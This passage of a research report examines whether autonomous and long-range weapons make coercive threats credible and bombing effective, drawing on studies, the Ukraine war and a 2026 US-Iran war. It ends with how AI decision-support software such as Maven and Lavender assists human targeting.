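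For that research, Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers who attended two American military colleges, the National Defense University and the Naval War College, between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that costly threats are less credible than theorists had assumed and that states can use drones to show resolve in new ways.

The survey is weak evidence for a general claim about drones. It covered confrontations in which one state had armed uncrewed jets, which were still in development, and the other did not. That excludes Russia and Ukraine, which both have huge numbers of drones. The officers judged hypothetical threats in a classroom, and officers sent by their governments to American colleges may not think like the leaders Washington tries to coerce. Even a leader who believes a threat may refuse to give in. Zegart was on the board of Kratos, which makes combat drones, when the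 research appeared.

The evidence for the older view is weak too. Chamberlain found that American attempts at compellence succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that she had only 19 cases, 11 from the Cold War and eight from after it. If the true success rate had never changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes, including a nuclear threat in 1953 that may never have reached China. If those three count as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later one.

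Sechser suggests that war is still too expensive for the United States rather than too cheap. In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi had little reason to fear an occupation of Libya, because President Obama had publicly ruled out ground troops. Sechser's point helps reconcile the two views, because drones can make a threat of more drone strikes credible without making a threat of invasion more credible.

Sterbenz and Trager, who write specifically about autonomous weapons, explain when cheap signals should work. In their model, a state is willing to fight if:

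pv − c > 0

A state's expected gain from fighting a war is pv − c, where p is its chance of winning, v is how much it values what is at stake, and c is its losses from the war. In an invented example, p is 0.6, v is 10 and c is 8. The result is −2, so a threat to fight would be a bluff. If autonomous weapons reduce c to 2, the result is +4, and the opponent has good reason to believe the threat even if no soldier is in danger.

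But c also includes the damage the enemy can do in return. If the enemy can inflict 7 units of damage on the attacker's cities, c rises to 9 and the result is −3, however cheap the drones are. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect cheap signals to work for strong states against much weaker ones. Equally matched states would still need costly signals, such as putting troops in harm's way.

Autonomy could also give a state a new way to remove its own option of backing down, because a weapon that retaliates by itself leaves nobody time to reconsider. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling accepted that such displays can impress people but did not want the United States to depend on them. An autonomous weapon could make Khrushchev's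 claim literally true, but a false alarm could set it off.

A threat can also fail because the opponent does not believe the strikes will ever stop. Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article in which Grieco and Hutto argue that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorists. Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes put terrorists under heavy pressure, but they make it harder to give clear warnings and credible assurances of restraint. The persistence that Zegart counts as an advantage adds to this problem, because a government that can keep striking with almost no risk or expense has little to prevent it from breaking its promise.

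### Is riskless war easier to start?

In the model, autonomous weapons make a threat credible by making the war worth fighting. This helps the side making the threat, but it also makes more wars worth fighting.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think this is a serious danger. Leaders who attack a weak state will face less opposition at home if fewer of their soldiers die, and rivals of similar strength may risk small clashes that grow into larger wars. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, so its argument does not depend on the weapons being inaccurate. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war but there were three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half.

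The paper also warns that a weaker side that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Schelling's theory suggests the same, because coercion needs a victim who can suffer or lose something. "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," he wrote. He was discussing drivers who try to scare each other off the road, but an army facing machines has the same problem and may look elsewhere for people to hurt.

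Surveys provide much of the evidence on whether people support force more readily when no pilot is at risk. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran experiments on Americans and described the effects as "important but nuanced". For *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, researchers gave people the same scenario with either drones or crewed aircraft. Almost 70 per cent were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*.

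These surveys make the worry plausible, but people who would send a drone into disputed airspace may not support a war. The questions were also about drones in general rather than weapons that select their own targets.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a different objection in his 2002 essay *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*. He argued that soldiers are entitled to kill each other because each side puts the other in danger. In his view, a side that faces no danger is acting more like a police force, and would need to show that the particular people it kills are guilty of something. One reply is that armies have always tried to strike without being struck, and that a government owes its soldiers whatever safety it can give them. That is a reason to take less risk, but it doesn't settle whether the ordinary rules of combat still make sense when one side takes none.

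*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best evidence that drones can make crises safer. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed, remotely piloted Predator, while the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people aboard.

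All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said the gloves were off. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. Some of their members made jokes (one officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?"), and the teams proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force instead.

The split is unlikely to be a coincidence, even with only seven teams. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever kind of aircraft they lost, the chance of all three being in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

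Real governments have sometimes behaved the same way. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

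The games had limits. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, rather than elected leaders who have to worry about voters, and nothing real was at stake. Each team lost only one aircraft, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. Restraint may also encourage attacks. In another war game, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. Machines would therefore make a poor substitute for the American troops in West Germany, whose deaths were supposed to guarantee a response.

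Lin-Greenberg's results concern what happens once the aircraft are in the air, so they do not contradict the argument that riskless war is easier to start. Drones could cause more incidents and also make each one less likely to escalate. If they led to four times as many incidents, each a third as likely to become a war, the number of wars would rise by a third. Nobody has measured either number well enough to say which effect is larger.

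The games also leave out what an armed drone does to the people it hits. A government can treat the loss of an uncrewed aircraft as minor, but if a strike kills its citizens, their deaths are just as serious whether or not the attacker had a pilot on board. If an autonomous weapon killed them by mistake, their government would also have to decide whether to believe the attacker's explanation.

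## Does punishment from a distance work?

Punishment from a distance has rarely forced a government to give up something it badly wanted. Bombing has worked better at stopping armies from taking or holding territory, usually with help from troops on the ground. By December 2026, years of long-range strikes had not made Russia or Ukraine accept the other's terms, and nine months of war had produced no settlement between the United States, Israel and Iran. Most of the weapons in these campaigns had a pilot or operator, or flew to coordinates that people had chosen beforehand, so these wars provide much more evidence about long-range strikes than about autonomous weapons.

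### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Judging a bombing campaign requires knowing what the attacker demanded, what it hit, what the opponent then did, and what else could explain the opponent's choice. Air forces tend to report what they hit, because photographs can show burnt-out buildings but not whether the opponent changed its mind.

The political scientist Robert Pape argues in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that the American firebombing of Japanese cities, which began in March 1945, made little difference to the outcome of the war. A naval blockade had already shut down Japan's main industries, and the government was willing to let civilians suffer. The campaign won praise as a great success because the burnt acreage was easy to measure, but the bombers could have done more damage to the economy by dropping mines in shipping lanes.

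The hardest thing to establish is usually what else could explain the opponent's decision to give in. A government under attack from the air may also be losing on the ground, running out of money or losing an ally, and its leaders seldom say honestly which of these made them give in. Attackers can also redefine their demands afterwards to match what they got.

### Forty cases of coercive bombing

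Pape looked for every strategic bombing campaign between 1917 and 1991 in which the attacker demanded something important, the target understood the threat, and neither side had a monopoly of force. These rules exclude cases such as Britain's bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934, which aimed to make them pay a $500 fine and hand over some criminals. He found 33 campaigns and split several where conditions changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases. He counted a case as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

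He then rated each target's civilian and military vulnerability. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability was high if the target could not be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory, even with extra military effort. The table shows how many cases of each kind succeeded.

| | High military vulnerability | Lower military vulnerability | Success rate |
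|---|---|---|---|
| High civilian vulnerability | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 50% |
| Lower civilian vulnerability | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 33% |
| Success rate | 82% | 9% | 40% |

Four of the successes involved nuclear threats. Excluding these cases, the success rate was one in three whether civilian vulnerability was high or low. Attackers succeeded in 12 of the 15 remaining cases with high military vulnerability, and in none of the other 21.

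Six cases come closest to a pure test of punishment, because conventional bombing put civilians in great danger but the target's military position was not yet hopeless. None of the six targets gave in. They were Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937, Britain in late 1940, Germany from 1942 to 1944, Japan in 1944–45 before the atomic bombs, and Afghanistan in the 1980s.

Vietnam is a useful comparison because the attacker and target stayed the same. The US bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 without getting what it wanted. In 1972 it bombed similar targets, killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, but the North returned to negotiations and halted its operations against the South for several years. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 article looking back on his book, Pape attributes the difference to a change in the North's strategy. Guerrillas need few supplies, so bombing did little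 to stop them. By 1972 the North was attempting a large conventional invasion, which American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together.

These numbers are weaker evidence on the value of bombing armies. Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940 both count as successes, but German troops were overrunning both countries at the time. Pape acknowledges that air power alone may not explain every outcome. His measure of high military vulnerability also comes close to describing a country that is losing, and he made these judgements knowing how the wars had ended. The table may therefore show mainly that governments concede when they are about to lose anyway.

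That objection does not help the case for punishment. If ground armies caused most of the successes, bombing contributed less to them. The six governments that endured heavy attacks on civilians still refused to give in.

### A second test

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested similar ideas on attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999. They used multivariate probit analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the chance of success when the others stay the same.

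Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability had no effect. The target's type of government had no effect either, so there was no sign that democracies give in more easily than dictatorships. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, which makes sense because the leaders deciding whether to comply would lose power and perhaps their lives.

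The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) reports a count of 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36 per cent. Successes included targets that gave in to a threat before any attack and targets that yielded shortly after the bombing began.

The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but they cover most of the same wars, so they don't confirm each other independently. The samples are also small, and judging differently who was vulnerable in a few cases could change the size of the effects. Many of those judgements would have to change before the results showed that bombing civilians works reliably.

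### The dispute over Kosovo

Kosovo is the best candidate for a war won by air power alone. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milošević, stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, withdraw his forces and let in peacekeepers. NATO leaders had publicly ruled out a ground invasion and expected him to give in quickly.

The bombing failed at first. NATO attacked 40 targets on the first night, but Serbian forces stepped up their assault on Kosovo's Albanians over the next two weeks, according to *Positive Objectives, Maximum Leverage*, a US Air Force officer's essay in The Strategy Bridge. NATO then expanded the campaign to power supplies, factories, state media and businesses that mattered to Milošević's wealthy supporters, and he gave in after 78 days of bombing.

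The Strategy Bridge gives this escalation much of the credit for Milošević's decision to yield, arguing that it eroded his support among the elite. It also lists his indictment for war crimes, the loss of Russian support and the threat of invasion as reasons. Pape considers the threat of invasion the most persuasive explanation. By June NATO had more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening roads in Albania to supply them. The day before Milošević yielded, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin publicly warned that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed. Pape adds that the bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, a modest number by historical standards, and that NATO was hitting fewer new strategic targets towards the end of the campaign.

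The low death toll is evidence against the idea that ordinary Serbs' suffering forced Milošević to surrender, but he may still have given in because NATO hurt the businesses of people with influence over him. NATO had also softened its terms. The proposal that Milošević rejected before the war would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia, while the one he accepted confined them to Kosovo.

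These pressures all grew during the same few weeks, so their timing cannot show which one was decisive. The bombing was probably necessary, since Milošević would have had little reason to negotiate without it, but nobody can show that it would have been enough without the troops at the border. The bombing involved crewed aircraft and cruise missiles, and people chose the targets.

### Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities and energy

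Russia began systematic attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. In June 2024, President Vladimir Putin set out terms for ending the war that included Ukraine withdrawing from four regions and promising not to join NATO.

In the spring of 2024 alone, Russia knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak winter demand. The attacks then grew much larger, and on one night in September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys. In early December 2026, it was still killing people in Kyiv with jet-powered drones.

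Ukraine had not accepted Russia's terms by then. Engineers repaired substations and built concrete shelters around transformers, neighbouring countries sold Ukraine electricity, and businesses bought generators. Foreign governments paid for much of the repair work and air defence. Russia could hurt Ukrainians, but help from other countries made it easier for them to hold out.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure mattered. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians willing to accept some loss of territory for peace rose from 10 per cent in May 2022 to 38 per cent in December 2024. Blackouts probably contributed, but so did casualties at the front, the failed counteroffensive of 2023 and doubts about American aid. Accepting some loss in a poll is also far from accepting Putin's terms.

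Some of these strikes are a form of denial, because arms factories need electricity and every air defence missile that protects a power station is unavailable at the front. Russian commanders may think this military value justifies the campaign, even if it never makes any Ukrainian leader give in.

Most of Russia's long-range weapons in this campaign have flown to preset coordinates. Operators can now steer some of the drones by radio link, and Ukrainian officials say that others choose targets themselves. Both kinds appeared only after years of bombing, so they could not have affected how Ukraine responded to most of it.

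### Ukraine's attacks on refineries and airfields

Ukraine's long-range campaign combines punishment with denial. President Zelenskyy has called the strikes "long-range sanctions", which suggests that he wants to make the war too expensive for Russia. Ukraine also wants the strikes to weaken Russia's armed forces.

Reuters calculated that strikes in August 2025 shut down about 17 per cent of Russia's refining capacity. Russia kept fighting, even though drivers in several regions queued for petrol and the government restricted petrol exports to keep more at home.

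The Russian state loses less from a refinery fire than pictures of the damage suggest. It can export some of the crude oil it can't refine and give the army priority over motorists for fuel. Oil prices may matter more than the strikes. If Ukraine cut the amount of oil Russia sold by a fifth while the price rose by half, Russia's oil income would still rise by 20 per cent. A similar problem arose in 2026, when the war with Iran pushed Brent crude to a peak of $126 a barrel in April, according to The Irish Times' *Trump warns of ‘massive attack’ if Iran fails to negotiate* (2026). The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) records that the US also temporarily lifted sanctions on some Russian oil.

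The airfield attacks are easier to assess, because a destroyed bomber can't launch missiles, whatever Moscow decides. After Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit around 20 and destroyed about ten. Even ten is a serious loss, since Russia no longer produces some of the types that were hit. But Russia still had other bombers, as well as ground-launched drones and missiles, and it continued its attacks.

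The clearest sign that either energy campaign influenced a decision came in March 2025, when Russia and Ukraine agreed to stop attacking each other's energy facilities for 30 days. Each had something to gain from a pause because the other could hurt it, but both were also under American pressure, so the agreement cannot be credited to the strikes alone. Each side soon accused the other of violations, and the agreement lapsed in April.

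Most of these weapons, including the Spiderweb quadcopters, were not autonomous in the strict sense, because people chose the targets.

### The war with Iran

Before the war, the US demanded that Iran end all nuclear enrichment, and Iran refused. The US and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. President Trump's stated goals were to destroy Iran's missile capabilities, eliminate its navy, prevent it from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon, and end its support for armed groups abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Trump also urged Iranians to take control of their government.

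Long-range strikes can destroy Iran's missiles and ships without its consent, but giving up enrichment and abandoning allies require a decision by Iran's leaders, and a change of government requires someone able to take over.

The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the clerics who choose the leader replaced him with his son Mojtaba. In March Pape told CBS News that states had been trying to topple regimes with air power alone for over a century and that "it has never worked". In April *Regime Change from the Sky* (Smith, 2026) explained that Iran was a particularly hard case because it had no organised opposition that could seize power, whereas rebels on the ground had taken advantage of the bombing in Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011. Trump later said that regime change had occurred anyway, but that is true only if replacing Khamenei with his son counts as regime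 change.

Iran retaliated across the region, firing over 900 missiles and 3,000 drones at 13 countries by 17 March, Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 2026). That is about 230 a day. Air defences stopped the vast majority, but the rest damaged oil terminals, gas facilities, ports and airports.

These strikes partly backfired, because Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in response. Germany made a similar mistake in 1917, when its submarine campaign failed to force Britain out of the First World War and helped bring the United States into it.

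Iran had much more success by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which most oil from the Gulf passes through. Shipowners stopped sailing once the risk was high enough, so Iran did not need to sink every tanker. The 32 members of the International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels from their reserves. Although the US was bombing Iran, it suspended sanctions until mid-April on Iranian oil that was already at sea, so Iran's retaliation briefly won it some relief.

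#### Two pauses and no settlement

A ceasefire began in early April. After talks failed, the US started blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. In June the two sides reached an interim deal to reopen the strait and stop fighting for 60 days while they negotiated. *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, 2026) reported that by 25 June oil had returned to its pre-war price and at least 20 million barrels had left the strait in a day.

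The deal was a weak result for the United States because it reopened a strait that had been open before the war and left the nuclear dispute for later talks. The fighting resumed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships, and the US restored its blockade the following week. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) observed in August that two major diplomatic efforts had brought only temporary pauses. That month a senior Iranian official said Iran would move from a defensive to a "fully offensive" policy (Hafezi, 2026, *Iran threatens to go on offensive in Strait of Hormuz*). In September the US destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at a base in Jordan and attacked ten commercial ships.

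By then the Human Rights Activists News Agency had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and 13 American service members had died, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council noted that complete casualty figures did not exist. The war had displaced up to 3.2 million people. The Pentagon estimated in November that it had cost the US $48.3 billion.

In December the blockade continued, Iran was still attacking ships, and Trump was threatening new strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*. CIA director John Ratcliffe predicted that Iran's oil revenue would dry up by the end of the month. Iran analyst Dalga Khatinoglu called the blockade "highly effective". Rajat Ganguly, who edits a journal on Asian security, doubted that the pressure had weakened Iran enough and thought Iran might have used the lull to rearm.

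If Iran gives way in 2027, the blockade will explain it at least as well as the bombing. A blockade also needs ships and aircraft to stay near Iran for months, within range of Iranian missiles, so it is not punishment from a safe distance.

#### What each side gained

The best case for the American and Israeli campaign is the damage it did. Smith argues that air power may well be enough if the aim is to set back Iran's nuclear and missile programmes for a few years and the attackers accept that they may have to return. The Trump administration said that American strikes on three nuclear sites in June 2025 had done great damage, but the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that they had delayed the nuclear programme by only months. The US returned to bombing Iran eight months after those strikes.

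Iran can say that its government survived the war and that it harmed its enemies. Raufoglu wrote in August, in *6 Months Into The Iran War*, that Iran still had leverage over Hormuz despite its military losses. High fuel prices also helped turn American voters against the war, and the Republicans lost control of Congress in November. But Iran did not get the blockade lifted permanently or stop US attacks. Neither side had forced the other to accept its main demands.

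The campaign relied heavily on crewed aircraft, guided bombs, and missiles and drones that flew to fixed coordinates. Planners used AI software to support their decisions, but such software is not an autonomous weapon. Weapons that attack moving ships are harder to classify, because many anti-ship missiles search for a target near the end of their flight. Some missile defences can also fire automatically under supervision. None of this suggests that weapons choosing their own targets decided the course of the war.

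### Does economic damage add up?

Supporters of long campaigns argue that each strike may achieve little but that the damage accumulates until the enemy can't go on. Whether it does depends on how fast the enemy repairs things. Suppose strikes disable a share h of a country's refining capacity every month, and engineers restore a share r of whatever is broken. The damage eventually settles at:

share out of action = h / r

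If each month strikes disable 5 per cent of capacity and engineers fix a quarter of the existing damage, the share out of action levels off at 20 per cent, however long the campaign lasts. Doubling the strikes would raise it to 40 per cent, and doubling the speed of repair would cut it to 10 per cent.

This simple model also shows how a long campaign could work. Large transformers and specialised refinery equipment can take a year or more to replace. Once a country has used up its spare parts, r falls and the damage rises, even if the attacker launches no more drones. A government may also run out of money for repairs. Repair times are therefore more informative to outsiders than the number of fires.

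Even severe damage may not change a government's decision, because the government chooses who bears it. In the First World War, Germany moved workers, animals and chemicals from farming to the war effort, and its people went hungry. Pape remarks that Germany in effect punished itself rather than let the blockade weaken its army. In Russia, Ukraine and Iran too, civilians usually run short of fuel and electricity before the army does.

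People who suffer under bombing may want to give in but have no way to make their leaders do so. In a 2019 history of air power for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Tami Davis Biddle concludes that civilians and war economies usually withstand bombing better than air forces expect. She adds that local coercion can overwhelm coercion from a distance. Iranians who hate the war may fear a drone strike, but they have more reason to fear the police, who know where they live. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters weeks before the war, so few people could have doubted that it would kill protesters again.

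Attacks can also make a government more popular, at least for a while, because people blame whoever is bombing them. Smith notes that British and German cities endured heavy bombing in the Second World War without political collapse, and that some people rallied around their leaders. Exhaustion may eventually overcome this effect, but no one can reliably predict when.

### Can distant strikes deter?

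Deterrence may be the best argument for long-range weapons, because discouraging an attack is easier than forcing a government to back down. The studies of bombing also miss many possible successes of deterrence. If a leader drops a plan to attack for fear of retaliation, there is no bombing campaign to study and perhaps no record of the plan.

The war with Iran provides some hints of deterrence on both sides. In December Khatinoglu argued that Iran risked having its infrastructure destroyed if it returned to full-scale war. At about the same time, reports emerged that the Trump administration had discouraged Israel from launching another operation. Perhaps each side feared what the other could still do, or Washington may have preferred to wait for the blockade to work.

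Fear of punishment did not prevent fighting for long. After June 2025, Iran knew that the US was willing to bomb it, but still refused to end enrichment. The US attacked even though it knew Iran could close Hormuz. Strikes and attacks on shipping resumed after each pause in 2026. At most, the threat of punishment seems to have limited the scale of the fighting at times.

### What autonomy might change

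Power stations, refineries and airfields do not move, so a cruise missile or a simple drone can already hit them if planners know the coordinates. Software that selects targets therefore adds little to this kind of punishment. Cheaper drones would let an attacker hit more buildings, but the defender could still repair them, and its leaders could still refuse to give in.

Pape similarly argued that precision weapons did not make attacks on economic and political targets more persuasive, because air forces could already destroy those targets with large numbers of unguided bombs. Precision weapons did allow aircraft to reliably hit tanks, bridges and command posts, which helped them defeat armies.

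Autonomous weapons may follow the same pattern. Their main advantage is against moving targets, such as the supply trucks that Ukraine's middle-strike drones hunt behind the front. Attacking these targets is a form of denial, which is the use of bombing with the better record, but it still tends to need soldiers on the ground. Pape calls the combination of air power and ground troops a hammer and anvil, because an army that gathers to face enemy troops becomes an easy target from the air, while one that scatters to avoid air attack becomes easier for those troops to defeat. If there are no enemy troops nearby, the army can scatter, hide and wait.

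## What do people still decide when software helps choose targets?

The American and Israeli armed forces both say that people approve the targets they attack. But software now does much of the preparatory work that staff used to do. It searches images for possible targets, ranks them and suggests which aircraft could hit them. The person who approves a strike may therefore know the target mainly through evidence that software selected.

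All of this software is decision support and does not fire weapons. The strikes it has helped plan mostly used crewed aircraft or missiles that flew to coordinates a person had approved, rather than autonomous weapons.

### Who does what in a targeting cell

A targeting cell is the group of staff who turn reports about an enemy into a list of approved strikes. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the 72-hour cycle for American air strikes planned in advance. Staff spend about 24 hours choosing and ranking targets and 30 hours matching them to weapons and aircraft, with some overlap, and they lock the target list 36 hours before the attack. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. It frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because a target that suddenly became urgent could have to wait three or four days.

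| Task | Without decision support | With decision support | Has the task moved to software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Analysts watch video and copy data between systems | Software combines the data and labels objects, and analysts check the labels | Mostly |
| Nominating a target | Staff build lists in spreadsheets and slides | Software flags candidates, and staff choose among them | Partly |
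| Estimating civilian harm | Analysts judge who is likely to be nearby | Software supplies maps, lists and sometimes the estimate | Partly; it varies between armies |
| Picking the weapon | Specialists match a weapon to the target, then find an aircraft | Software ranks aircraft and launchers, and specialists plan the attack | Partly |
| Approving the strike | A commander decides, often with a lawyer's advice | A commander decides, and software passes on the order | No |

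Gathering evidence has changed the most. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

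Keeping target lists in spreadsheets was slow and dangerous. Headquarters often had different versions, so a planner with an old copy could attack a building that a colleague had already moved to the no-strike list. A shared database makes that mistake less likely.

To estimate civilian harm, analysts consider who will probably be near the target at the time of the strike and how far the blast will reach. They may recommend a smaller bomb or a different time. Software can help with the estimate, but someone still has to decide how many civilian deaths the target would justify.

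Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can choose weapons reliably and would leave the choice to experienced staff. CSIS describes software that compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. These are different parts of the job, since working out which jet can arrive first is a routing problem, while choosing a warhead that will destroy one building without damaging the next takes expertise.

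Decision-support software can also greatly reduce the number of staff needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison overstates the software's benefit because exercises are easier than wars.

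On Cukor's figures, if 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did roughly the work of 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who never had to collect data could do a third as much. Most of the work cut was drudgery, but on these figures the amount of human analysis also fell by two-thirds.

### Maven in American use

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the technology company Palantir. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

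In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator uses one program to select a possible target that software has marked on a video or map, compare ways of attacking it, order the strike and watch the result. With artillery, the software can send the firing order straight to the unit once a person approves.

American officials have confirmed that they use AI this way in combat. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes that month. She said a person checked every step involving AI.

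Those checks mattered because the software made many mistakes. In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. Those figures are more than two years old, so the software may have improved. They also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, which are the errors that could get civilians killed.

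The Pentagon does not publish how often Maven suggests a target before a person does, or how often people reject its suggestions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff mostly use it as a search tool or mostly follow its suggestions.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Gospel software recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. The army has acknowledged using it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system could produce 100 in a day.

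Lavender deals with people, and its use is much more contested. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army accepted this list early in the war although it knew about one entry in ten was wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army routinely allowed strikes that were expected to kill between 5 and 20 civilians when the target was one low-ranking suspect, who was often at home with his family.

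The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm before every strike.

The two accounts agree that software organised information about suspected militants and that people approved the strikes, but they differ on whether an entry in the system came at the start of an investigation or near the end of one. Six officers are better evidence than one, but they were anonymous and could not speak for every unit. The army has not published records of how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected, which could support its version.

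According to the same officers, software also estimated how many civilians were in a house. If half a neighbourhood's residents had left, it would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so the house probably held either ten people or none. If the suspect was at home, ten was the better guess. An officer who approved the strike because five deaths were within the limit would have based that decision on an estimate that was probably too low.

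### Strike planning in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using AI to sift data. DefenseScoop reported that he did not name the systems and that he promised "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

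Official statements confirm that AI helped sort information, but most of the detail about how comes from journalists and researchers. CSIS, for example, cites reports that staff used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, through Maven. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

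Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, described a much larger role for AI in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planners were asking AI which targets to attack and what to use against them, then having it build the plans. That may be true, but the article gives no example.

In the most disputed strike, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

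Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. Erfan's title mentions only AI. An old image can mislead a person as easily as a program, though a larger staff might have noticed that it was old.

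The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The results were still unpublished in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedure requires it, but that would not show what the person knew about the building or how far they relied on Maven.

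### Agents that build whole attack plans

Most older targeting software follows rules that programmers set in advance, such as raising an alert when a vehicle crosses a line. An AI agent is more flexible. It uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to turn a goal written in plain language into a series of steps. It then uses other programs to carry out the steps, checks the results and tries again if they fall short.

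The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is introducing a set of such agents called Agent Network. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says they will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It adds that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

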